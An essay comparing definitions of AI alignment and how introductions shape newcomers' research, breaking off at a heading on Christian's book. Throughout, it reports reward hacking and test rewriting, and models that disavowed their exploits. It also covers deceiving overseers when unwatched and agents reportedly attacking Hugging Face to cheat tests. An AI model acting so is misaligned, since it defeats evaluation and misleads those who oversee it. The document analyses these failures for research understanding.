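# How introductions to AI alignment define the field and influence what newcomers work on

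## Introductions to AI alignment and the people who use them

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend or value. Researchers disagree about whose intentions should count and which failures belong to the subject. Some include both unfair hiring software and runaway AI agents, while others use the term only for agents that pursue goals their makers did not intend and resist correction. Most people first learn about alignment from a popular book, podcast, video or short course, and whoever made it has already taken a position on what the subject includes.

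How do these introductions define alignment, and what do they leave out? Does the definition newcomers encounter change which problems they work on, or do they choose introductions that suit their existing interests? Understanding these questions requires some knowledge of how AI systems go wrong and who studies the failures.

### How a model comes to learn the wrong thing

Ordinary software is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units arranged in layers, with a number called a weight on every connection between them. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. They show the network an example, score its output, and use a training algorithm to adjust the weights so that the network will score slightly better on similar examples. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

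*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages of developing today's general-purpose models. In pre-training, developers train a neural network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, from which it learns general patterns. In post-training, they refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which means giving higher scores to the outputs they want. The scores may come from people or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check.

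The network is trained on examples and scores that only stand in for the aim, never on the aim itself. Rogero (2026) gives everyday cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI). User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing a set of tests stands in for working code. Where the stand-in differs from the aim, training optimizes for the stand-in.

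Training examples can mislead a system when they accurately reflect a bad record. Amazon once developed a system to rate job applicants and trained it on ten years of data in which most of the candidates were men. The system came to favour men, and Amazon abandoned it. Such a system is called a classifier because it sorts cases into categories, and this one was biased because it systematically preferred one group for no good reason. In a narrow sense the training had worked, since the system had learned a pattern that was in the records. Deleting each applicant's sex from the data might not have fixed the bias, because other details on an application often correlate with sex.

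Another problem is that people often can't tell what a network has learned. Rogero describes a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, in which models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A doctor who saw only the diagnosis "pneumonia" would not have known about this shortcut. Even an engineer who can read every weight in such a network may not know whether it responds to the lung or to a mark that one hospital's machines leave on the image. The inner workings of far larger models also "remain poorly understood", according to Bengio and colleagues.

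Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which offers a partial way round the problem. Rogero reports that reading these steps helps developers catch cheating, but that penalising what they find there during training can produce a model that still cheats and no longer mentions it.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not want. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal, to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course, but Clark and Amodei assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets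 each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The boat agent need not have had any notion of a race, but ignorance of a task's purpose no longer explains such behavior in language models. The evaluation nonprofit METR, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code and then, when its testers asked, disavowed the strategy they had used. Instructions did little to reduce the cheating. In one set of METR's figures that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

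Models differ widely in how often they hack rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested a range of models on tasks that use software tools and found exploit rates from zero, for two Claude models, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It is unsettled whether more capable models do it more often, and Rogero lists studies that point each way. The consequences have grown since the boat race. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them.

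### Two communities

The problem of biased classifiers attracted different people than the problem of reward-hacking agents. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) outline where each group came from.

The AI ethics community consists of researchers who study fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use. They draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. The Amazon system is the kind of case they study. They would not consider it enough to correct the model, and would also ask why the company's past applicants were mostly men, who decided to automate the judgement, and what an applicant could do about being rejected. They see the failure as one of people, institutions and software together, so their remedies include regulation and giving affected people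 a say in design.

The AI safety community concentrates on severe or catastrophic harm, although the term "AI safety" could cover any harm from AI. Roytburg and Miller trace this focus to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much more capable than people could cause human extinction if its goals were wrong. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives great weight to preventing such a disaster. For the safety community, the circling boat is a harmless, small-scale example of the danger. A far more capable agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it just as single-mindedly, even if doing so harmed people.

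Ethics and safety researchers both see the opacity of AI systems as a problem. Ethics researchers want transparency, so that a person who is refused a loan can learn why. Safety researchers want interpretability, and many pursue mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. Explaining a decision to a customer is a rather different job from tracing a computation through a network, even if the people doing either would say that they are opening the black box.

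Critics of AI safety say that speculation about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from harms that are happening now, mostly to people who are already badly off. The engineering side replies that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into anything one can build into a model. Roytburg and Miller think the two programmes complement each other and want them to merge, though they found that members of the two communities seldom write papers together.

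Terms such as "AI safety" also vary in scope. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts as well as the dangers of advanced systems. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the other subjects to other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel. Someone who learned what "AI safety" means from the first edition would have a broader idea of it than someone who learned it from the second.

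### Books, broadcasts and courses

Popular books are for readers who may never program, and their authors have different backgrounds. Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem* (2020), is a science writer. Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), is a computer scientist at Berkeley with his own proposal for how to build AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to persuade the public that the race to build superhuman AI has to stop. A reader could pick up any of the three as "the book about AI alignment".

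Podcasts and videos about AI alignment vary in how much background knowledge their audience needs. Robert Miles makes YouTube explainers for people with no prior knowledge. On his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan interviews researchers at length about their work, and a listener without some technical background will struggle. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, also runs an interview podcast and is openly interested in what its listeners go on to do.

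Starter courses are for people who are thinking of joining the field. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs online courses in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator, and student societies run similar reading groups at universities. Participants usually have to apply, so a course reaches far fewer people than a successful book, but a much larger share of them might become researchers. Courses are therefore a likely place to find an effect on research careers, but the effect is hard to prove because people who apply for a course on AI safety were already interested in the subject.

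### Why a first research agenda can matter

Researchers do not work on "alignment" in general. They work within a research agenda, a set of problems and methods that a group of people pursues together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Clark and Amodei cite in their account of the boat race, is a good specimen. Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical programme, and it named five problems:

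- keeping a system from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal;
- preventing reward hacking;
- supervising a system when people can check only a small part of what it does;
- letting a system try new things without doing damage as it learns;
- keeping its behaviour reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

The boat is an example of reward hacking, and the X-ray models are an example of the last item, since they failed on scans unlike those they were trained on. A newcomer learns from an agenda like this what counts as a problem, what a result would look like, and whose papers to read.

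Other agendas require different skills. Mechanistic interpretability takes programming and a lot of patient experimentation on neural networks. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, may involve no experiments. Auditing hiring software for bias requires statistics and some knowledge of employment law. Someone who spends a year on one of these gains skills, contacts and perhaps a first publication, but only part of that carries over to the others.

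The large studies of how much a researcher's starting point matters over a career come from science in general rather than from alignment. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They grouped each pair's papers into topics, based on which papers later authors cited together, and measured how far the mentee had moved from the mentor's topics. Scientists who became highly cited had often begun in a side area of the mentor's expertise and then established their own direction. Impact was highest among mentees who moved a moderate distance from their mentors, and lower among those who stayed very close or went very far. So where people start does seem to affect their later work, though not permanently. However, the sample contains only scientists with at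 least 20 papers, so it misses anyone whom a bad first topic drove out of research.

Mentors also connect newcomers with future collaborators. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, studied 250,838 pairs of advisers and doctoral students at American universities and looked at whom the students worked with after graduating. In mathematics and computing, students of late-career advisers had 24% higher odds than students of early-career advisers of publishing with one of the adviser's collaborators without the adviser taking part. But students of early-career advisers published more, and across all fields their odds of getting a faculty job were 27.5% higher. Students weren't randomly assigned to advisers, so some of the difference may come from who chose whom. Still, if a newcomer's first research agenda determines their first mentor, it may also determine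 many of their later co-authors.

Changing fields has drawbacks, but the best measurement of them found that they were fairly modest. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university. Applicants who moved an average distance from the field of an earlier degree were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted than comparable applicants who stayed in their field, against a baseline of 15%. Those who were admitted and enrolled took longer to graduate, but published about as much as the others and received about as many citations. A recommendation from someone in the new field may remove most of the penalty at admission, although that result was not statistically significant on the main measure.

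These are moves between disciplines, and most moves between alignment agendas are smaller. Going from bias audits to agent foundations would be close to changing disciplines, but going from one kind of experiment on language models to another is probably much easier, and a newcomer who starts with such experiments can undo a poor first choice fairly easily.

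## What counts as alignment: merged and separate definitions

A merged definition counts fairness, interpretability and agentic risk (the danger from runaway AI agents that resist correction) as parts of one alignment problem. A separate definition uses "alignment" only for agentic risk and gives bias and other present harms another name. Someone who stops auditing hiring software and starts studying deceptive language models has changed fields under the separate definition but not the merged one. Several well-known definitions fall between the two.

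### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still used the term "Friendly AI" in its drafts in October 2014, but had switched to "aligned AI" by late November. In the online forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a MIRI staff member recalled that Stuart Russell had suggested the new term. Another contributor asked Russell, who said he had not coined it. Russell's own phrase was "value alignment". MIRI dropped "value" because it didn't want people to mistake one part of the problem, teaching a machine what to value, for the whole.

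In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's first paper to use the term "aligned", Soares and Fallenstein (2014) applied it to a "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". They expected that a superintelligent agent would by default have a reason to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Avoiding this meant solving three problems: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their early mistakes. A hiring classifier is not smarter than people, so it can't be aligned or misaligned in this sense.

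Yudkowsky wrote a looser version for Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. His *AI alignment* defines the subject as how to develop "sufficiently advanced" machine intelligences so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". He compares an AI system to a rocket that someone has to point in the right direction. He dislikes the term "AI safety" because nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. His definition includes any method that leads to good outcomes, but only for sufficiently advanced machines. Without that restriction, it would cover nearly all work that makes AI better for the world, including audits of hiring software.

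*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, traces how the term then spread. The researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016. A newsletter and the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, adopted it in 2018, and Brian Christian put it on the cover of a popular book in 2020. By then it had several meanings.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined alignment much more narrowly than Arbital. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is now known as intent alignment. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because A was trying to do what H wanted and was only wrong about what that was. Better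 knowledge would make A more useful but not more aligned. Under this definition, an aligned system can even make moral mistakes.

In a 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano described the stereotypical bad case as a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, such as one that wants a future full of paperclips when people want to flourish.

Christiano's definition leaves out two problems that others include. The first is working out what is right, or what people ought to want, and the second is confining an AI system that wants the wrong things, which manages a difference in preferences without removing it. He said a broader definition would be defensible, but that the additional problems seemed much less urgent to him and would probably need totally different techniques.

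He also admitted that his wording was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a neural network to try to do something. Inferring its aims from its training objective seems to be a mistake, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction but humans do not generally try to have as many children as possible.

### Whose wishes, and which ones

A system that tries to do what its operator wants is aligned in Christiano's sense, even if what the operator wants is unfair. Philosophers who write about value alignment also ask what a system should be aligned with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, the most influential of them, distinguished targets that people had tended to conflate. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists several of these targets and their drawbacks.

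The differences show up when a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan with a flawed budget is any good. The chatbot praises the plan, and the user is pleased and comes back the next day. An agent that follows instructions does literally what the user says, while one that follows expressed intentions does what the user meant, which was presumably to give an honest opinion. An agent that follows revealed preferences goes by behaviour, and this user's behaviour shows a liking for praise. An agent that follows informed preferences does what the user would want if rational and well informed, so it would point out the flaw in the budget. Revealed preferences are a poor guide because people prefer some things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, by which he means moral beliefs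 and principles.

But people disagree about values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that alignment research has mostly imagined one machine serving one person. When one machine serves many people, somebody has to decide whose views prevail. Society has to agree on principles to stop some people from imposing their views on everyone else. Value alignment therefore has a political side that intent alignment lacks.

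*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) defines value alignment about as broadly as possible. It treats essentially any problem internal to a model as a value alignment problem, including the control of superintelligent AI. If people value staying in control, then a system that escapes control has the wrong values by definition. On this view, agentic risk, which MIRI took to be the whole subject, is one part of a much larger subject. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise treats value alignment as a class of problems rather than a single challenge.

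### Four aims in one survey

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) give the fullest merged definition in *AI Alignment*, a long survey meant to be suitable for beginners. They acknowledge that no definition of alignment is universal, and describe the goal as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. They divide this goal into four aims, abbreviated as RICE. Robustness means that a system works reliably in varied conditions and under attack. Interpretability means that people can understand its decisions and that it does not hide its reasoning. Controllability means that people can direct it and intervene when necessary. Ethicality means that it respects society's norms and values, including by not being biased against particular groups.

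This definition covers both a biased classifier and an AI agent that resists shutdown, though under different aims. But Ji and colleagues treat misuse and negligence as sources of AI risk separate from misalignment, so a criminal who gets an obedient model to write malware has not revealed an alignment failure unless the developers meant the model to refuse.

Machine-learning papers often use "alignment" more casually. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify a usage they call Task Reliability, in which a system is misaligned to the extent that it falls short of doing its task as well as possible. A captioning model that misses the dog in a photograph would be slightly misaligned. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, on training language models to follow instructions, similarly used "not aligned" for models whose answers were untruthful,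 toxic or unhelpful.

### Any work that reduces harm

"AI safety" seems to have a more obvious meaning than "alignment." *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked.

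Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the same researchers often talk as if it were false. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and an operative concept, which determines what they apply a word to in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then said it was particularly concerned with existential risks. A well-known agenda from researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined its subject as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Bias, privacy and misinformation fit the broad part of each definition but fall outside the emphasis that follows. Other writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would leave out philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend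 to seek power, even though those arguments helped found the field.

The Safety Conception is broad, but it doesn't cover all of AI ethics. Some ethics researchers ask who has the right to exercise power through AI, or what a company owes to someone its software has already wronged. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify this as work on legitimacy or justice, which can matter even if it prevents no future harm.

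### Five cases

The definitions are easier to compare on concrete failures:

- A court uses a risk score to predict who will reoffend, and it wrongly flags people from one racial group more often than others.
- A photo classifier attaches wrong and sometimes insulting labels to dark-skinned people, because few of its training images showed them.
- A chatbot flatters its users, because the people who rated its answers in training liked agreement.
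- A coding agent, told to make a program pass its tests, rewrites the tests.
- A model behaves well while it expects people to be watching, and pursues a different goal when it does not.

| Case | MIRI, 2014 | Intent alignment | Value alignment | The four RICE aims | Safety Conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased risk score | Outside the subject | Hard to apply: a score isn't trying to do anything | Misaligned, if the term covers more than agents | Misaligned: ethicality | Included |
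| Mislabelling classifier | Outside the subject | Hard to apply; looks like a lack of ability | Misaligned, if the term covers more than agents | Misaligned: ethicality and robustness | Included |
| Flattering chatbot | Outside, unless smarter than people | Depends on whether it is trying to help or to win approval | Misaligned: it serves revealed preferences only | Misaligned: untruthful output | Included |
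| Agent that games its tests | Outside, but a small model of the danger | Misaligned if it knows the operator would object | Misaligned: it follows the letter of the instruction | Misaligned: reward hacking | Included |
| Model that deceives its overseers | The central case, once it is smarter than people | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned: controllability and interpretability | Included |

Ji and colleagues discuss bias, sycophancy, reward hacking and deception, so the verdicts under RICE are close to their own. The other verdicts come from applying each definition's wording, and some are debatable. *The Linguistic Blind Spot* notes that Gabriel writes about artificial agents rather than AI systems in general. A risk score is a formula that turns a person's record into a number, so it is hard to call it an agent. Applying value alignment to it requires extending the term, as *The Linguistic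 Blind Spot* does.

The chatbot and the coding agent are the difficult cases for intent alignment because the verdict depends on what is going on inside the model. Two chatbots could flatter a user in exactly the same words, yet one that does so because it has wrongly concluded that the user wants encouragement is aligned, like the assistant who bought apples, while one that does so to get a good rating is misaligned.

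The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left better evidence of their intent than most incidents provide. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports that METR called the attack a "misalignment incident", and quotes one agent's reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope". The agent then reasoned that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing the same, and that it should continue. It understood what people wanted, so Christiano's exception for honest mistakes doesn't apply.

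The risk score raises a different problem. The court may have asked for a prediction based on past records and received an accurate one, so it is unclear whether anything is misaligned. Großmann notes that some writers use "misaligned" for a departure from a set target and others for any harmful result. He objects to the second usage because almost any bad outcome can be called unintended afterwards, which lets misalignment explain any failure without helping to predict it. He would rather set the target beforehand, much as negligence law judges people on what they could have known when they acted.

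That is a good reason to avoid judging by hindsight, but it does not settle whether bias belongs to alignment. A court can decide in advance that its score must not make more mistakes about one group than another. If the score then does, it has missed a target the court had already set, so it is misaligned even in Großmann's stricter sense.

### Two meanings of interpretability

The word "interpretability" appears in both merged and separate accounts, but it can refer to two kinds of work. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application.

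Many AI ethics researchers would say that the applicant is owed an explanation. The bank could offer a counterfactual, such as that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more a year. This gives the applicant something to check, challenge or act on. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place this kind of explanation in a field called algorithmic recourse, which helps people understand and contest decisions that have gone against them. The explanation can help the applicant without revealing how the model combined its inputs, and the applicant may be entitled to it even if the bank learns nothing that would improve the model.

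Mechanistic interpretability aims instead for a causal account that lets people predict and steer the model on inputs nobody has tried yet. For example, a researcher might find a group of units that responds to certain postcodes, follow its effect through later layers, and switch it off to see whether the loan decision changes. Safety researchers want such an account mainly because a deceptive model could pass every test of its behaviour. The account may involve hundreds of components and be of no use to the loan applicant.

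Ji and colleagues put both kinds of interpretability under one heading, which covers tools for looking inside neural networks and making decisions comprehensible to users and others with a stake in them. There is some basis for combining the two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some concepts of discrimination depend on how a system reached its decision as well as on what it decided, so finding those postcode units could matter in a discrimination case. But a project can succeed at one kind of interpretability without succeeding at the other. A newcomer who hears that "interpretability is important for alignment" could reasonably decide either to interview rejected loan applicants or to learn how to analyze the internals of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models).

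### The case for merging

The first premise for merging the definitions is that the failures all happen because the system learns a stand-in for what its developers want. Amazon's hiring tool learned from past applicants, the flattering chatbot learned from ratings, and the agent that rewrote its tests learned from scores for passing them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both were in the text the models learned from.

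Besides bad stand-ins, Ji and colleagues describe another cause, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its developers rewarded the right one. In the video game CoinRun, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin that was normally at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end anyway. The X-ray models that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia went wrong in much the same way, by relying on something that coincided with the target during training but not later. The CoinRun case therefore does not clearly favour separate definitions, even though it concerns an agent with a goal. The failures still share a cause, but only at a rather high level of abstraction, and knowing that cause gives developers little help in choosing a repair. They can put the coin in a different place during training, but a similar fix isn't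 available for Amazon's ten years of past job applications.

A second premise is that the same methods serve both kinds of work. Ji and colleagues list the aims that each method serves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, contributes to both controllability and ethicality. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, mainly contributes to robustness and ethicality. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that two groups could run similar experiments on a current model, and only one might present its results as a contribution to preventing catastrophe. If the experiments are alike, putting them in different fields seems arbitrary. This strongly supports shared conferences and training, but it supports a shared definition less strongly, since doctors and astronomers use the same statistics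 but work on different problems.

The remaining premise is about whose values AI systems serve. Aligning a system with anyone's wishes favours those wishes over other people's, whether the system scores defendants or runs a company. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, connects this with the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, where Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. Wang argues that talk of risk to humanity treats everyone as equally exposed, and so leaves out the question "safety for whom?". Christiano could answer that this is a real problem but a different one. He asks how to get a system to try to do the right thing, and leaves open which thing is right. The answer is coherent, but it means that a system that faithfully serves a tyrant counts as a success of alignment.

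Harding and Kirk-Giannini finish by arguing that if funders and governments chose safety projects purely by how much harm each could be expected to prevent, a rule that automatically favoured catastrophic risks would sometimes make them pass over a better project. The rule would also shut some useful experts out of policy discussions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

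### The case for separating

Jha and colleagues make the best recent case for the other side, and they begin by distinguishing harms by their cause. Harms from incompetence occur because a system is bad at something, as when a predictive policing model has learned crude associations from biased records. Harms from misdirected competence would occur because a system is good at something. For example, a model can only deceive its overseers if it is competent enough to keep the deception up.

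A fix for one kind of problem can therefore make the other worse. Researchers concerned with social harm would welcome a language model that makes things up less often, because it would spread less misinformation. Someone worried about an AI takeover may see a more capable model with the same unknown goals, and may object unless it comes with specific countermeasures. If work on both problems is called alignment, a company can announce progress on alignment when one group of alignment researchers thinks it has made matters worse.

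As Jha and colleagues recognise, their distinction between competence and incompetence does not separate AI ethics from AI safety. Some social harms grow with competence, such as those from highly persuasive chatbots and from recommendation systems that powerful people use to shape what others want. Using the distinction to define alignment would therefore include some AI ethics problems and exclude others. Jha and colleagues don't ask ethics researchers to give up the word. They recommend that papers specify which concept of alignment they use, that conferences set up reviewer pools for the different concepts, and that researchers make the differences clear to policymakers and the public.

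Losing control of superintelligent systems could also do far more damage than any biased risk score. Ji and colleagues set out the usual argument in four steps: people build superintelligent systems, the systems pursue large-scale goals, those goals conflict with human intentions and values, and humanity loses control of its future. If each step has a reasonable chance of happening, the expected harm is enormous. They cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI at 5%, though they warn that such answers may depend on the wording of the question.

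Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that high stakes are a reason to prioritize work, not a reason to define a field around it. They argue that if preventing catastrophe is the most valuable safety work, it will be prioritized on its merits under a broad definition too. This is logically right, but it assumes that funders can agree on the merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe will prove no more valuable than other safety work, whereas MIRI thinks almost nothing else matters. People who expect to lose an argument about priorities have an understandable reason to prefer a definition that settles it in their favor.

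Christiano's argument from language is more modest and harder to answer. He argues that researchers need a term for the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want, so that they can discuss it without also discussing what people ought to want. He said he had no strong view on whether that term should be "alignment". A merged field could meet this need by using "intent alignment" for the narrow problem and "alignment" for the whole. Someone could accept much of both positions, because the arguments for merging mostly concern institutions such as conferences, teams and budgets, while the better arguments for separating concern vocabulary.

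### Distraction and vagueness

Two accusations keep the camps divided even when their definitions are compatible. The first, which Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument, is that worry about extinction takes limited resources from work on present harms. Its moral premise is that it is unjust for people with real injuries to have to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

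Whether safety takes resources from ethics is a factual question. A donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have paid for bias audits, or might have given the money to a malaria charity. Roytburg and Miller state the argument without testing it, but some of their figures are relevant. They collected papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety, so safety had not crowded ethics out of those conferences. But two of the conferences were devoted to ethics, and we can't tell from these counts how many ethics papers there would have been if nobody had worried about extinction. The data also don't cover grants or politicians' attention.

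Concern about catastrophe has narrowed some policy documents and not others. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety matter, with California's SB 1047, a bill about mass casualties and very large financial losses. The *International AI Safety Report* also dropped bias when it narrowed its scope for 2026, although it left the subject to other bodies. But President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, jobs and biological weapons. None of this establishes that people harmed by AI today ended up with less help.

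Merged and separate definitions of alignment both have drawbacks. Under a merged definition, bias audits and research on deception compete for the same alignment budget. Separate definitions may give ethics its own budget, but a company can then advertise its commitment to "safety" without fixing its biased products, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as safety-washing.

The second accusation, which Roytburg and Miller call the Scoping Argument, is that ethics recommendations are too vague to implement. Ji and colleagues partly answer this. They consider fairness clearer than other human values, and define it as the absence of prejudice or favouritism towards people based on their inherent or acquired characteristics. Engineers have methods for reducing bias in the training data, during training, and in the results afterwards.

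The definition becomes less clear when applied to the risk score. Suppose that in two groups of 100 defendants, 50 people in the first and 20 in the second go on to reoffend. The score flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 do. The score seems fair in that 80% of its flags are correct and it catches 80% of reoffenders in both groups. But it also flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%.

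This is not a flaw that better engineering could remove. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches. The share of innocent people it flags is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ for any score that correctly flags some reoffenders and wrongly flags some people who don't reoffend. Each standard of fairness is precise enough to implement, but choosing between them means deciding who should be harmed by the mistakes, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

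Großmann finds the same kind of choice in work on language. One well-known method for removing bias from a model's word associations broke the link between "female" and "receptionist" but kept the one between "female" and "queen", so somebody had to judge which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

It is also strange for supporters of intent alignment to call ethics research vague. Christiano conceded that "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying", and that nobody could build an aligned system without a clearer idea of it. Ethics research, by contrast, has produced several precise, competing measures of fairness. Some of its recommendations are still hard to formalise because they are not addressed to the model. For example, a right to appeal against a risk score is specific, but the court has to provide it.

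### Five questions for any introduction

An introduction's own definition is not enough to classify it, for the reason that Harding and Kirk-Giannini gave: people can define a field broadly and then talk about only part of it. A book might promise to cover all the ways AI goes wrong and spend nine chapters out of ten on superintelligence. Five questions give a fuller picture:

1. How does it define alignment, or AI safety if it uses that term instead?
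2. What is its opening example? A biased court score and a machine that refuses to be switched off suggest different subjects.
3. How much of its space does it give to each topic, in pages, minutes or weeks?
4. What does it leave out that other introductions treat as central?
5. What does it tell people to read, learn or apply for next?

Arbital's short introduction defines alignment in terms of good outcomes from advanced machines, and its first illustration is the rocket. Nearly all of its listed topics concern powerful agents, including how to correct them, how to limit their impact, and how they might reason about themselves. The list does not include fairness or bias. The page recommends that newcomers read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, introductions to decision theory and probability, and a general AI textbook. These readings would give a newcomer a good start on agent foundations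 but teach them almost nothing about auditing a risk score.

Ji and colleagues' survey is a less clear case. Its definition is merged, and it covers fairness as well as deception. But it opens with the growing capabilities of AI systems, and its section on why alignment matters moves from biased language models to possible human extinction within a page or so. It directs beginners to a website with tutorials and collections of papers, which could lead them to work on almost any part of the field.

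## How popular books define alignment

The best-known popular books on alignment describe different problems, although they share some examples. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* uses a merged definition. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are about losing control of machines more capable than people. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) rejects the idea of alignment.

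| Book | The problem | Opening example | Where most of the space goes | Where it points the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | Models that don't do what people want or respect their norms | Sexist word associations, a court's risk score and the circling boat | Prediction, reinforcement learning and learning from people, with three chapters each | Most kinds of machine-learning research, including fairness |
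| Bostrom | Controlling a superintelligence | Sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg before they know how to tame an owl | How superintelligence might arise, what it would want, how to control it | Philosophy, strategy and methods of control |
| Russell | Machines that pursue fixed objectives | Aliens who email humanity to say they will arrive in a few decades | The dangers of the usual approach to AI, and a replacement for it | Machines that are unsure what people prefer |
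| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superhuman AI with goals nobody chose | An open letter of 2023 about extinction | Why such an AI would kill everyone, and a story of how | A campaign for an international halt |
| Bender and Hanna | Hype about "AI" | Senators discussing the probability of doom, then wrongful arrests | Work, social services, art, journalism and science | Resisting hype and dealing with present harms |

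### Christian's nine chapters

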